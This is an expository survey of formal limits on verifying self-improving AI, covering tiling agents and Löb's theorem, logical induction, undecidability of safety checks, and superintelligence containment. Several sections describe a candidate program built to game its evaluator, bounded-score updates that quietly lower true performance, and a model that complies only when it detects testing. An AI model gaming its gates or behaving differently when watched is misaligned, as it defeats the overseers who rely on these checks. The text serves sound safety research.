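In 48 experimental histories that used search components from the Darwin Gödel Machine and a similar system, selecting programs by old test scores kept an unsafe program in use in 22, although the archive contained a correct one each time. When the experimenters updated the stored scores, the system selected a program that passed every original test in all 48 histories, but independently written tests still found unsafe behaviour in three. In a related set of 72 histories, retesting only the programs used as starting points for new edits left 22 unsafe programs running at the end, while retesting the programs about to run left none.

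Zhang and colleagues also found that a sound gate can leave a system unsafe. If the current program and every proposed replacement fail the tests, a rule that keeps the current program after a rejection leaves an unsafe program running. This happened in 14 of 84 trials that began with a program known to fail. Going back to the original program restored safety in all 14, but that works only while the original is still correct. When a different change in the rules made every stored program wrong, the safe course was to stop the agent until a new program passed. With full testing before each deployment, the edited programs in the main study ended up fully correct and cost over 43 per cent less to run, not counting the cost of the tests.

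## Tiling agents and the difficulty of proving a successor trustworthy

The tests and budgets of the last section depend on a layer that the AI cannot alter. A more ambitious design would let the AI replace everything, including the part that judges replacements, as long as every new version applies the same standard as the old one. Researchers call such designs tiling agents because the standard repeats from version to version like a tile across a floor. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff found that the most natural design, in which each version acts only on proof, conflicts with a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

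### Trusting proofs that nobody has seen yet

Suppose agent A reasons in a theory T, and G is the statement that no disaster happens. A performs an action only after it finds a proof in T that the action leads to G. Building a successor is also an action, so A may build agent B only if it can prove in T that doing so leads to G. B is faster and has better ideas, but it follows the same rule with the same theory.

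A usually can't predict exactly what B will do, so it can't check each of B's actions in advance. If A runs a railway and B is a better scheduler, A cannot list B's schedules for next year without doing B's work. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) attributes to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff a "Vingean Principle", that a result about tiling must allow for an agent that cannot predict its successor's choices. The name refers to the novelist Vernor Vinge, who found that he could not write convincing characters much cleverer than himself. *Vingean Reflection* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2015) describes the aim as enabling an agent to reason reliably about far more intelligent future versions of itself.

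A therefore has to argue from B's rule:

1. B performs an action b only if T proves "b leads to G".
2. So whatever b turns out to be, T proves "b leads to G".
3. So b leads to G.

A can establish the first two lines by reading B's program. The third also requires the principle that whatever T proves is true. This inference is easy to overlook because people make it so readily, but A has to make it inside T, since A acts only on proofs in T.

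### Löb's theorem

Write □φ for "T proves φ". The principle A needs is □φ → φ, for every statement φ that B might prove. Löb's theorem is that T can prove □φ → φ only for those statements φ that it already proves:

if T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

The sign ⊢ means "proves". The theorem holds for any theory that contains basic arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list.

The proof uses a sentence ψ that amounts to "if this sentence has a proof, then φ". Gödel's method of self-reference gives such a sentence, and T proves that ψ is equivalent to □ψ → φ. Suppose that T also proves □φ → φ. If T proves ψ, then it also proves □ψ, and the two together give a proof of φ. This argument can be carried out within T, so T proves □ψ → □φ. Combined with □φ → φ, this gives □ψ → φ, which is equivalent to ψ, so T proves ψ. T therefore also proves □ψ, and φ follows from □ψ and □ψ → φ.

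If T proves □φ → φ for every φ, then by Löb's theorem T proves every φ, including 0 = 1. An agent using such a theory could prove that any action is safe. If T is consistent, A cannot take the third step of its argument, so it cannot approve of B in this way. This problem is called the Löbian obstacle, and a Gödel machine seems to face it too whenever the rewrite it considers is another program that acts on proofs.

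The problem also arises outside arithmetic. The proof of Löb's theorem needs a self-referring sentence and three rules: an agent that believes an implication and its premise believes the conclusion, an agent that believes something believes that it believes it, and an agent believes every theorem of its logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they admit self-referring sentences. One of these logics assumes only that the agent has no contradictory beliefs. Even that assumption is enough to cause the inconsistency, because "I do not believe that 0 = 1" is equivalent to "if I believe that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". The paper offers two weaker logics that avoid the inconsistency, but they model only knowledge and belief, and an agent that builds successors would need much more.

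### Successors with weaker theories

A theory can consistently include the assumption that everything a weaker theory proves is true. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Let T₁ be T₀ plus this assumption about T₀, let T₂ be T₁ plus the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₃ can then approve a successor that uses T₂.

| Agent's theory | Strongest theory in the list it can trust in a successor | A fact it can prove that its successor cannot |
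|---|---|---|
| T₃ | T₂ | T₂ is consistent |
| T₂ | T₁ | T₁ is consistent |
| T₁ | T₀ | T₀ is consistent |
| T₀ | none | – |

The last agent can still act, but it cannot approve a successor that uses Peano arithmetic. Each generation can also prove less than its parent, although self-improvement is meant to make agents more capable.

Designers could start at a much higher index. A short program can list the axioms of T with the index one billion, and an agent that begins there could go through the billion self-modifications that Yudkowsky had in mind. The lost strength is a small drawback, since it concerns statements that rarely matter in engineering. The approach works less well if an agent that keeps running has to justify trusting its own next decision, because each decision would then use up a level, and a machine that makes a billion decisions a second would run out of levels in one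 second.

Benja Fallenstein, a researcher at MIRI, described a chain with no last member in *An Infinitely Descending Sequence of Sound Theories Each Proving the Next Consistent* (2013). One way to build such a chain is to count down from an unknown number. Every possible proof in ZFC, the standard form of set theory, is given a code number, and x is the code number of the first proof of a contradiction, if there is one. Agent number n uses Peano arithmetic plus the statement "if x exists, the theory T with index x − n is consistent". If x exists, the countdown starts at x and each agent is one level below the last. If ZFC is consistent, as nearly everyone believes, x does not exist and the countdown never ends. Each agent can prove that the next agent's theory is consistent by considering these two cases.

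These agents prove only that the next theory is consistent. That is enough for claims like Kang and Kim's Safe(P). It is not enough for a claim that something will eventually happen, because a consistent theory can prove such a claim even when it is false. The theories still get weaker at each step, as Gödel's second incompleteness theorem requires.

### One theory for every generation

Parametric polymorphism, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also considered, lets all the agents share one theory. The term comes from programming, where it describes a piece of code written once for any type of data. The theory here contains a symbol κ that stands for some whole number, and no axiom fixes which one. For every statement φ(κ), the theory has the axiom

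κ > 0 → ( □φ(κ) → φ(κ − 1) ).

If the theory proves something about κ, an agent may conclude that it holds for κ − 1. This principle is slightly weaker than the one Löb's theorem rules out, and the theory is consistent. The axioms make no claim when κ is 0, so everything the theory proves is true for 0. The axioms are therefore true for 1, then for 2, and so on.

The weaker principle works for goals about avoiding something. Each agent acts only if it has proved that its action causes no failure during the next κ steps. If A spends one harmless step building B, which follows the same rule, then B will act only if it has proved that there is no failure in the κ steps after that one. From this A may conclude that there is no failure in the first κ − 1 of those steps. Adding its own harmless step gives A the κ steps without failure that its rule requires. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove.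 B and every later agent can use the same argument, and since κ could be any number, the chain never fails.

A goal such as "the button gets pressed some day" does not fit this pattern, because B's proof would have to guarantee something even when κ is 0, and at 0 the axioms give A no reason to rely on it. Successors can also lose some mathematical strength. A proof that uses the theory's own consistency works only if κ is at least 1. If A can assume that κ is at least 5, it can trust a successor that assumes κ is at least 4, but not one that assumes 5. Fallenstein discussed a loss of this sort in a 2013 note, *Decreasing Mathematical Strength in One Formalization of Parametric Polymorphism*.

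Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar later applied the idea to proof software in *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (2015). They used HOL4, a program that checks every step of proofs written in higher-order logic, and built a mathematical model of HOL4's own logic inside it. For a given statement φ, their code proves that φ means the same thing inside the model and outside it. Whatever the logic proves is true in the model, so showing that φ is provable establishes φ itself.

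This doesn't violate Löb's theorem, because building the model requires an extra axiom that the modelled logic lacks, which is that a very large infinite set called a large cardinal exists. Once more, a stronger system is used to justify trust in a weaker one. Fallenstein and Kumar showed how to use an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals to extend the method to "model polymorphism", a scheme related to the one with κ and intended for systems that replace themselves. Their work shows that people can carry out this kind of reasoning in complete formal detail, but because the theorem prover has no goals, it doesn't show how an agent would use that reasoning.

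### The procrastination paradox

A theorem of Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong shows that sound theories cannot support an endless line of agents in which each fully trusts the next. Yudkowsky (2013) reports the result in *The Procrastination Paradox*. If every theory in an infinite series extends Peano arithmetic and proves that the next is sound, then all of them have only nonstandard models. A nonstandard model is an interpretation of the axioms that contains extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary whole number. A theory that is true only in such models is false about ordinary numbers.

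In the argument behind the name, someone wants a button pressed at least once, on any day, and leaves the job to a sequence of agents, one for each day. The agent for day n uses the n-th theory and presses the button unless that theory proves that a later agent will press it.

The first theory proves that tomorrow's agent will either press the button or refrain because its own theory proves that a still later agent will press it. The first theory also proves that tomorrow's theory is sound, so in the second case a later agent does press it. Today's agent therefore has a proof that somebody will press the button after today, and does nothing. Every later agent reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button, although every agent has a proof that somebody will.

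The theories may still be consistent, because no finite calculation refutes "someone will press the button eventually". However many days pass without a press, one could still come later. In a nonstandard model, the press happens on a "day" after all the ordinary ones. A checker that looked only for contradictions would therefore pass these agents, even though they would never press the button.

A reader of *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, a post on the Alignment Forum, objected that the agents' argument is just a recursion without a base case. If there is a last day, or if the designers build in a quantity that falls at each handover and cannot fall forever, someone will press the button. The reader doubted that the paradox needed solving. One answer is that even a person with unlimited time sees immediately that the way to get the button pressed is to press it, so a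 formal account of trust without this insight lacks part of good reasoning.

A real machine has a finite life, and a deadline would remove the paradox. But a designer who allows agents full trust in their successors has to remember the deadline, because omitting it would not make the theory inconsistent and so reveal the mistake. As a different safeguard, Fallenstein suggested using only utility functions that give very little weight to sufficiently late actions. Delaying the button press would then reduce the agent's utility.

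### Whether real systems would meet the obstacle

Critics on LessWrong argued that MIRI had made the problem harder than it was. They said an AI can choose rewrites that are easy to verify. It might divide the possible states of the world into finitely many regions and list every transition between regions that could occur, including some that never do. A program could then determine safety from the resulting finite diagram. More generally, the designers could require each rewrite to come with a proof that it is safe. This would exclude some safe rewrites that nobody can prove safe, but the critics did not think that a serious loss.

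Defenders of the research replied that MIRI had started by requiring a proof with every rewrite. A designer who finds this rule reassuring is relying on proved statements being true, and the AI has to use the same reasoning about its successor. This obstacle arises whether or not some safe rewrites lack proofs. The first version can't examine the millionth in detail, because much cleverer systems will have designed it on principles the first version doesn't understand. The first version can only reason that each version approves only safe successors, which again requires the step that Löb's theorem blocks.

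The reply is correct about the logic, but one form of the critics' proposal still works. Suppose a fixed gate, outside the part of the program that changes, admits a new action-choosing module only with a proof that the module is safe for as long as it is in use. The gate doesn't have to prove its own reliability, because the trust in T comes from the people who installed it. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI paper* similarly proposed requiring every successor to keep one fixed logic and impose the same requirement on its own successors. The commenter asked whether being unable to improve that logic was too severe a drawback.

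Fixed axioms are probably enough for many systems, since engineers have relied on the standard axioms of mathematics for a century without an upgrade. The harder case is a module that builds another machine outside the gate. If the new machine would itself act on proofs, the gate has to verify it in advance, and the obstacle returns. Demski's 2024 project description *Seeking collaborators* defines tiling broadly enough to include this case, as the question of when one agent will choose to modify another. A commenter on the project description asked whether researchers could set the obstacle aside by assuming a "fixed meta level" in the learning algorithm, below which the AI could still become very powerful. The commenter thought the obstacle mattered for an AI that improves itself to superintelligence, but would have been more excited about the easier problem with a fixed meta level.

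In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), Nik Weaver suggested another restriction, allowing the second agent to think but not to act. The second agent becomes a theorem-proving assistant, and the first agent decides what to do with each result. The first agent can follow the steps of a particular proof and reach the conclusion for itself, which is much easier than approving in advance every judgement the second agent might make. Weaver noted that for a machine that modifies itself, the restriction could amount to a limit on which parts of its code it may rewrite.

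Another, broader objection was that people predict themselves and each other fairly well without reasoning by formal proof, so a capable AI might too. A defender replied by imagining a critic's brain running as a computer program and making billions of small changes to itself, checking each one by careful but ordinary reasoning. The defender expected the emulated critic either to end up with different values or to stop early for lack of confidence, and knew of no remedy except formally verified proof for most of the changes. The error budgets of Wu and colleagues now provide a partial alternative.

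The critics also asked for a concrete example of an AI hindered by Löb's theorem, and said their experience with program analysis suggested the theorem would not be an obstacle. The defender could offer toy models but no realistic system, arguing that nobody could write down any general AI. That is a fair reason, but it means the obstacle's importance depends mostly on a guess that a safe self-improving AI would rely on something close to formal proof.

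### From proof to probability

An agent that reasons with probabilities doesn't need to assert that everything it proves is true. It could use a weaker rule, such as "if I will later consider φ 90 per cent likely, then φ is about 90 per cent likely". Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not apply to probabilistic reasoning, but according to Demski and colleagues, he did not prove a positive result about tiling.

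The same year, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found a way for a theory to discuss its own probabilities, in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*. Let P(φ) be the probability the system assigns to φ. The system satisfies their reflection principle if, for all fractions a and b,

a < P(φ) < b implies P( a < P(φ) < b ) = 1.

If the probability the system assigns to φ lies strictly between a and b, the system assigns probability 1 to the statement that it does. They proved that some coherent assignment of probabilities satisfies this for every sentence at once.

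A modified liar sentence shows why the inequalities are strict. Let L be the sentence "P(L) is less than one half". If P(L) were below one half, say 0.4, the system would assign probability 1 to that fact, and therefore to L, which contradicts P(L) being 0.4. If P(L) were above one half, say 0.6, the system would assign probability 1 to L being false, so P(L) would have to be 0. P(L) must therefore be exactly one half. The system can then be certain that P(L) is between 0.499 and 0.501, or within any closer limits around one half, but not whether it is below one half. This avoids the contradiction because the system's knowledge of its own probabilities can be as precise as anyone likes without being exact.

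The proof shows only that such a P exists, and Demski and colleagues note that the system is not computationally feasible. The system also fails the procrastination test, because an agent using it can be certain that the button will be pressed even though no agent ever presses it. This kind of reflection is knowledge of one's own probabilities, which could still be badly wrong about the world.

*Logical Induction* (Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that a reasoner has not yet had time to prove or refute. It uses an imaginary market in which a share in a statement pays 1 if the statement is true, and the share's price, between 0 and 1, serves as the statement's probability. Every day the reasoner proves a few more statements and adjusts the prices, while traders bet on patterns they find in the prices.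 The prices form a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. The paper gives an algorithm that produces such prices, but it is far too slow for practical use.

The precise sense in which a logical inductor trusts its later self is as follows. Let P and E with the index n be its probabilities and expectations on day n, and let f(n) be some later day. For a suitable sequence of sentences φₙ and thresholds pₙ, which a program must be able to generate efficiently (the thresholds may also depend on the market's prices so far),

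Eₙ[ 1(φₙ) × I ] ≳ pₙ × Eₙ[ I ].

Here 1(φₙ) is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false. I indicates whether the later probability of φₙ exceeds pₙ, rising smoothly from 0 to 1 over a narrow band above pₙ, which keeps out liar sentences like L. The sign ≳ means that any amount by which the left side falls short of the right shrinks to zero as n grows.

For example, let φₙ be the statement "the 10ⁿ-th digit of π is a 7". The inductor may give φₙ a probability of about one in ten today. But its conditional probability for φₙ, given that its later self assigns φₙ more than 0.9, will eventually be at least about 0.9, provided that the probability of this condition doesn't become vanishingly small. If the conditional probability stayed too low, a trader could repeatedly buy the underpriced bets and make unlimited profits, which the definition of a logical inductor rules out.

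This is progress on the Löbian obstacle, because the inductor trusts conclusions it hasn't reached yet without proving them true. But the theorem holds only in the limit and gives no bound on when that trust becomes reliable. It also covers only beliefs that the same algorithm produces by running longer. A logical inductor has no goals and builds nothing, so a designer would still have to show that an agent using one would not change how it chooses actions.

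### Tiling for agents that maximize expected utility

Demski and colleagues took up that question in 2025. In their terms, one agent trusts another, relative to a stated set of possible modifications, if it does not prefer to make any of them when it has the chance. A property tiles if an agent, when making earlier decisions, trusts its later ones with respect to changes that could violate the property. They also hope to apply tiling theorems to people's trust in an AI, and to an AI's willingness to let people change it.

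Researchers working on tiling agents studied updateless decision theory, which the computer scientist Wei Dai introduced in 2009. An agent following it chooses the response it would have wanted to commit to beforehand, judged by its original beliefs. In the standard example, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that has just seen heads can only lose by paying, but judged in advance, a policy of paying is worth half of $100 minus half of $10, or $45. Before the toss, agents that follow more familiar decision theories would want to bind themselves to pay, which gives them a reason to modify themselves, whereas an updateless agent would pay without any modification.

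In one version of the theory, the agent chooses a complete policy, a response to every possible observation, in a single calculation. The tiling theorem for this version is almost immediate. If the world is "fair", meaning that results depend only on the agent's outward behaviour, then any policy that includes a self-modification has an equally good counterpart that behaves the same way without one. Demski and colleagues call the result unsatisfying, because an agent that has settled everything at the start never needs to trust a later decision.

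Their main theorem concerns a version of the agent that chooses each response separately, which can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose the agent must press a red or a green button twice, with its memory erased in between. It receives $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. It will choose red if it thinks the probability that its other choice is green is below one third. The agent would gain by modifying itself to choose green, so the theorem has to assume that such situations don't arise.

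The proof compares modifying oneself with only pretending to. Suppose an agent could solder its circuits so that it will choose action X tomorrow. Under a fairness assumption, this is worth as much as pretending to solder and then choosing X anyway, which can't be worth more than the best combination of an action today and an action tomorrow. The remaining assumptions imply that the agent expects its usual decision rule to do as well as this best combination, so it never strictly prefers modifying itself. As the Vingean Principle requires, the agent doesn't need to know which action it will take tomorrow, only that its usual rule will choose it.

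The assumptions are strong. Each self-modification may fix only one later response and may not force any further modification. The agent must also expect its later choice to do at least as well as the best possible one. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before knowing what it is, and concede that the assumption almost violates the Vingean Principle. An agent could meet this condition and still be mistaken about its own competence. The conclusion is also fairly weak, since an agent that doesn't strictly prefer a change may be indifferent to it and could still make it.

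Demski and colleagues present these results as mathematical sketches, and want to replace the idealized beliefs with something like a logical inductor's. This is difficult because an updateless agent consults its original beliefs, and a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. Such an agent should use what it has learned since, except where there is a good reason to act on an earlier commitment. In a variant of the coin example, the agent first sees some tosses of a biased coin, and the predictor considers that evidence when deciding whether to pay. The agent should then pay its $10 only if it puts the chance of heads below 10/11. They don't yet know how to get the same behaviour when the agent learns from further calculation rather than observation.

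*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a later manuscript on a personal website, claims to weaken the assumption about the value of later choices. The agent may underestimate that value, as long as the average shortfall over all steps so far tends to zero as the agent learns. If the argument is correct, it would remove some of the idealization, but the agent could still greatly underestimate the value at individual steps.

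For proof-based agents, researchers know what Löb's theorem rules out and have schemes that get around it when the goal is to avoid something, though these schemes lose some generality. They have no comparable result for an agent that learns, acts and has limited time to think. Demski and colleagues conjecture that further conditions on such an agent's beliefs would yield tiling theorems that are more realistic, "if still woefully unrealistic".

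## Theorems on what no checker can decide

Löb's theorem limits what an agent can prove about successors that reason as it does. Older results limit what any program can determine about programs in general. Researchers have used these older results to argue that nobody can contain a superintelligence, and that no automatic check can approve exactly the right self-improvements. The mathematics is mostly sound and mostly old, but it implies less about guarantees for one particular AI than some of the papers' titles suggest.

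### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program, started on a given input, will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936, in a slightly different form, that it is undecidable. Suppose a program D always gave the right answer. We could then number all programs and write a program G that takes a number n and uses D to find out whether program n stops on input n. G runs forever if D's answer is yes and stops if it is no. G has a number too, say g. When G is run on input g, it does the opposite of what D predicts. D is therefore wrong about G, so D cannot exist.

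In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this to almost every question about what programs do. He proved that a property is undecidable if it depends only on a program's behaviour and some programs have it while others don't. Suppose a program that runs forever without doing anything visible lacks the property, and let q be a program that has it. Given any program M and input w, we can write a new program that first runs M on w without showing anything and then behaves like q. If M stops, the new program behaves like q and has the property; otherwise it behaves like the silent program and lacks it. Anyone who could decide the property could therefore decide whether M stops. If the silent program has the property, the same argument works with a q that lacks it.

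The restriction to behaviour matters because a checker can decide some questions about a program's text. For example, it can use a simple search to find out whether the text contains an instruction to delete files.

### One bad run and all the good ones

Safety and unsafety are both undecidable, but unsafety is easier to prove. One bad run is enough to show that a program is unsafe. Proving that an endless program is safe takes more than running it, because the next step could always be the bad one.

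A set of programs is confirmable if some procedure eventually answers yes for every member and never for a non-member, though it may run forever on non-members. The unsafe programs are confirmable. If the safe programs were too, alternating between the two procedures until one answered would decide whether any program is safe, which no procedure can do. So the safe programs are not confirmable. A search through all the proofs in a sound theory never confirms an unsafe program as safe, so it must fail to confirm some safe ones.

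In the preprint *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) gives an example based on Goldbach's conjecture that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. A program checks 4, 6, 8 and so on, and opens a safe if it finds a number that is not such a sum. The program is therefore safe exactly if the conjecture is true. Nobody has proved the conjecture or found a counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸. Pérez-Acle tested the program for up to a million steps, which covered every even number up to about two million, and it passed every test. A control program built on the false conjecture that all squares are below one million opened the safe at step 1,001. A proof of Goldbach's conjecture would show that the first program is safe, which running it for longer cannot do.

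A better search for violations doesn't remove the asymmetry. Kang and Kim, also in a preprint, consider an AI that proposes possible exploits while a checker tries each one, up to some limit. An exploit that works proves that the program is unsafe. If the search reaches the limit and reports that no exploit exists, the report is wrong for infinitely many unsafe programs, however good the AI is. If it were wrong for only finitely many, someone could decide safety by keeping a list of the exceptions. Kang and Kim use this result to compare the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face with the mathematical proofs that OpenAI published that October. Systems that propose and test candidates can find either a working exploit or a correct proof, because each is a single finite object that a machine can check, but the absence of exploits is not such an object.

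### A candidate that contradicts the gate

Error budgets and Gödel machines both rely on a gate that decides whether to adopt a change. *The Self-Improvement Problem*, a preprint by Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), proves that no gate can accept every improvement and nothing else.

They use a very simple score. A program scores 1 if, started on input 0, it stops and outputs 1, and otherwise it scores 0. The gate V takes the current program p and a candidate q, and always stops with a verdict. It is sound if every candidate it accepts scores higher than p, and complete if it accepts every candidate that does. Let p be a program that outputs 0, and let q do the following:

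1. Run V on p and q.
2. If V accepts q, output 0.
3. If V rejects q, output 1.

If the gate accepts q, then q scores 0 and is not an improvement, so the gate is not sound. If the gate rejects q, then q scores 1 and is an improvement, so the gate is not complete. The program q must refer to its own code, which Kleene's recursion theorem allows, and it always stops because the gate does.

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that, for a single gate, this nearly restates Rice's theorem. Their proof is useful partly because it produces the troublesome candidate, a simple formal version of an AI that games its evaluator. They have also published versions of their main proofs for the proof checker Lean.

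It is also impossible to build a searcher that returns an improvement from every list of proposals that contains one, even though this requires less than judging every candidate. Suppose the list starts with a candidate that outputs 0 if the searcher picks it and 1 if it doesn't, followed by copies of p. If the searcher picks this candidate, it has picked something no better than p. If it doesn't, the candidate is an improvement, and the searcher has returned either nothing or a copy of p.

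Letting the gate toss coins doesn't help. Suppose such a gate always stops and gives the wrong verdict with probability at most one third. An ordinary program could follow every possible sequence of tosses, calculate the exact probability that the gate accepts, and accept if it is at least one half. That program would never be wrong, which the theorem rules out. Hiding the gate's code from the AI helps only in practice. The AI may be unable to construct a candidate that the gate misjudges, but one still exists, so the general guarantee is still false. The AI may also learn to predict the gate from past verdicts.

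The theorem rules out only the combination of soundness and completeness. A gate that rejects everything is sound, and one that accepts everything is complete. A gate that accepts only proven improvements, like the Gödel machine's, is sound if its proof system is, but it misses infinitely many real improvements. Under the score used here, the difficulty is proving what the current program, p, scores. A finite run shows that q outputs 1, but p may score 0 because it never stops, and no proof system can establish that in every case. The theorem does not cover a gate that consults a human, because such a gate is not a program, but the theorem gives no reason to think that the human will always judge correctly.

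According to Pérez-Acle, another preprint, *Algorithmic unverifiability of safety for fixed and recursively self-improving systems* (2026) by J. P. Gumbau Mezquita, also derives a limit for self-improving systems from the halting problem. Self-improvement would probably not avoid the limit, because a program and all the successors it will ever write amount to one larger program, and whether any of them ever does harm is still a question about what one program will do.

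### What a time limit repairs

All these proofs require candidates with no limit on their running time. Moser and colleagues show that the problem disappears if a candidate scores 1 only when it outputs 1 within T steps, and if the gate considers a limited number of proposals. The gate can then run every candidate for T steps and return one that scores higher than p, if any does. The contradictory candidate fails because it would have to run the gate, which takes more than T steps.

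What the gate guarantees, though, is only an improvement in the bounded score. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which the bounded score rises each time and the true score falls. With six tasks, it goes like this:

| Version | Solved within the limit (bounded score) | Solved after the limit | Failed | Solved in all (true score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
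| First update | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Second update | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Third update | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Each update makes the AI complete one task quickly and give up on another. The gate already counts slow successes as failures, so it doesn't detect the loss. None of the updates refers to the gate or is designed to deceive it. This seems a more realistic worry than the contradictory candidate, since a developer who optimizes for speed on a benchmark could produce such a series by accident. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit, which would reveal the lost successes in this example. They leave open how fast the true score can fall when the AI adapts to the schedule of these longer evaluations.

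A time limit also doesn't make checking quick. Pérez-Acle considers a program that runs the checker on its own code with the limit T, opens the safe if the verdict is "permitted", and does nothing if the verdict is "forbidden". Any checker that finishes early enough for the program to act before T is wrong about it. A checker that is right about every program must therefore spend roughly the whole limit on some of them, which gives it little advantage over running them in a sandbox. A faster checker must sometimes be wrong or give no verdict. Pérez-Acle tried eight checkers on programs written against them like this, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran the program for the full limit was right every time, and the other seven were wrong every time.

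### Which rules a finite record can settle

Most of Pérez-Acle's paper concerns a gatekeeper who reads a program and must decide whether it may run. The gatekeeper may take as long as necessary but must support each verdict with evidence that a machine can check. The answers depend on the rule:

| Rule | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can evidence confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
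| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whichever of two secret memos the program receives | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |
| Any of these rules, applied only to the first T steps | Yes | Yes |

An observer can't always confirm that a program follows the rule about memos, or that it breaks it, because the observer sees what the program publishes but not whether it has stopped. Two reports that agree so far may differ later. If one report continues and the other doesn't, the second may have ended, which would leak the secret, or it may just be slow. The rule about requests has the same problem, because an answer today doesn't guarantee an answer to the next request, and a missing answer may still arrive.

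Pérez-Acle proves a general test for rules about visible behaviour. Evidence can confirm that each program in a category belongs there exactly when programs enter the category by producing one of a set of finite records that a machine can list, and nothing they do afterwards removes them. Breaking the rule about the safe passes this test, and so does a requirement such as "publishes a signed attestation before acting". Pérez-Acle therefore advises writing requirements as things a program visibly does. This is good advice where it applies, but a signed attestation proves only that the program has published one, and many of the harms people worry about can only be described as things that must never happen.

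A sound certifier also fails to approve some safe programs that are not much longer than the certifier. For any sound certifier, one can write a program that searches for the certifier's approval of the program's own code and opens the safe if it finds that approval. A sound certifier can't approve this program, because the program would then open the safe. The search therefore never succeeds, and the program is safe. Pérez-Acle built such programs for four simple certifiers. Each was about 940 characters longer than its certifier, and none opened the safe or gained approval.

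Someone who trusts the certifier can follow this argument in a minute and conclude that the program is safe, although the certifier will never certify it. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025), also a preprint, treats this conflict more generally. It derives limits on reasoning systems that are both accurate and trusted, even when they may decline to answer.

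To estimate how often a gatekeeper would meet programs like these, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions, and left out those whose correct label the methods could not determine. Only 1.6 per cent were unsafe. Among the longest unsafe programs, an 8-step test wrongly passed 30.2 per cent, a 16-step test 2.9 per cent, and a 32-step test 0.2 per cent. A 64-step test missed two unsafe programs in the whole sample, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none.

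For the rule about memos, by contrast, the test wrongly rejected between 0.03 and 0.37 per cent of compliant programs, depending on length, however far beyond 64 steps it ran. All the programs rejected at the longest limit published the same endless sequence in both runs but at different speeds, so the two reports never matched when the test stopped.

The simulation shows that the obstacle is rare among random programs. It gives little reassurance about programs written by a capable AI, which are not random and might include some designed to pass the check. Pérez-Acle makes no claim about how often that would happen.

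### Complexity and behavioural tests

Two other preprints reach similar-sounding conclusions by different routes. Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, uses the length of the shortest program that prints a string x, which is the string's Kolmogorov complexity K(x). The string here records an AI's input, its output and the policy it should follow, and P(x) means that the output complies with the policy. Hasan proves that for any sound theory there is a size beyond which the theory never proves a statement of the form

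P(x) and K(x) > n.

The proof uses a program that searches all proofs in the theory until it finds one showing that some string x has no description shorter than n bits, and then prints x. Suppose that n is one million and the program is 10,000 bits long, not counting n. Writing down n takes a few dozen more bits, so the program is a description of x far shorter than a million bits. This contradicts what the theory proved about x. A sound theory proves only true statements, so it can't contain such a proof.

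Hasan's theorem doesn't support the conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases of high complexity. The theorem concerns proving compliance and high complexity together, and the limit comes entirely from the complexity, since Gregory Chaitin had shown in 1974 that a theory can't prove K(x) > n for large n. If the policy is that a car's speed must stay below 50, a verifier can read the speed from any record and prove compliance, however long and random the rest of the record is, even though it can't prove that the record is random.

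*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents a theorem about what a finite set of behavioural tests can reveal about a model that can recognize a test. Suppose one model always follows a norm and another follows it only when it notices signs of testing. If every test has such signs, both models pass, so passing shows only that a model complies when tested. The theorem depends on stated assumptions about what models can do and what testers can observe.

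Santos-Grueiro's limit comes from a lack of information, so faster computers would not remove it. Pérez-Acle's gatekeeper has both the program's code and the rule, and is limited only by what can be computed. Looking inside the model might help Santos-Grueiro's tester, so the result is a reason to look for proofs about a model's internals as well as an obstacle to judging the model from outside.

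### Can anyone contain a superintelligence?

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021), a peer-reviewed paper, is the best-known application of the halting problem to AI. It defines a containment procedure as one that stops a program from acting when it would harm people and otherwise lets it run. The proof constructs a program that runs an arbitrary program in isolation and then harms people. The combined program does harm if and only if the isolated one halts, so deciding whether programs do harm would decide the halting problem.

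To extend this result from programs in general to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to run any program on any input. They conclude that the containment problem is "incomputable". In a press release titled *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, the Max Planck Society said that no single algorithm can determine whether an AI would harm the world. The theorem shows only that no algorithm gives the right answer for all programs, although the press release could easily be read as a claim about each AI separately.

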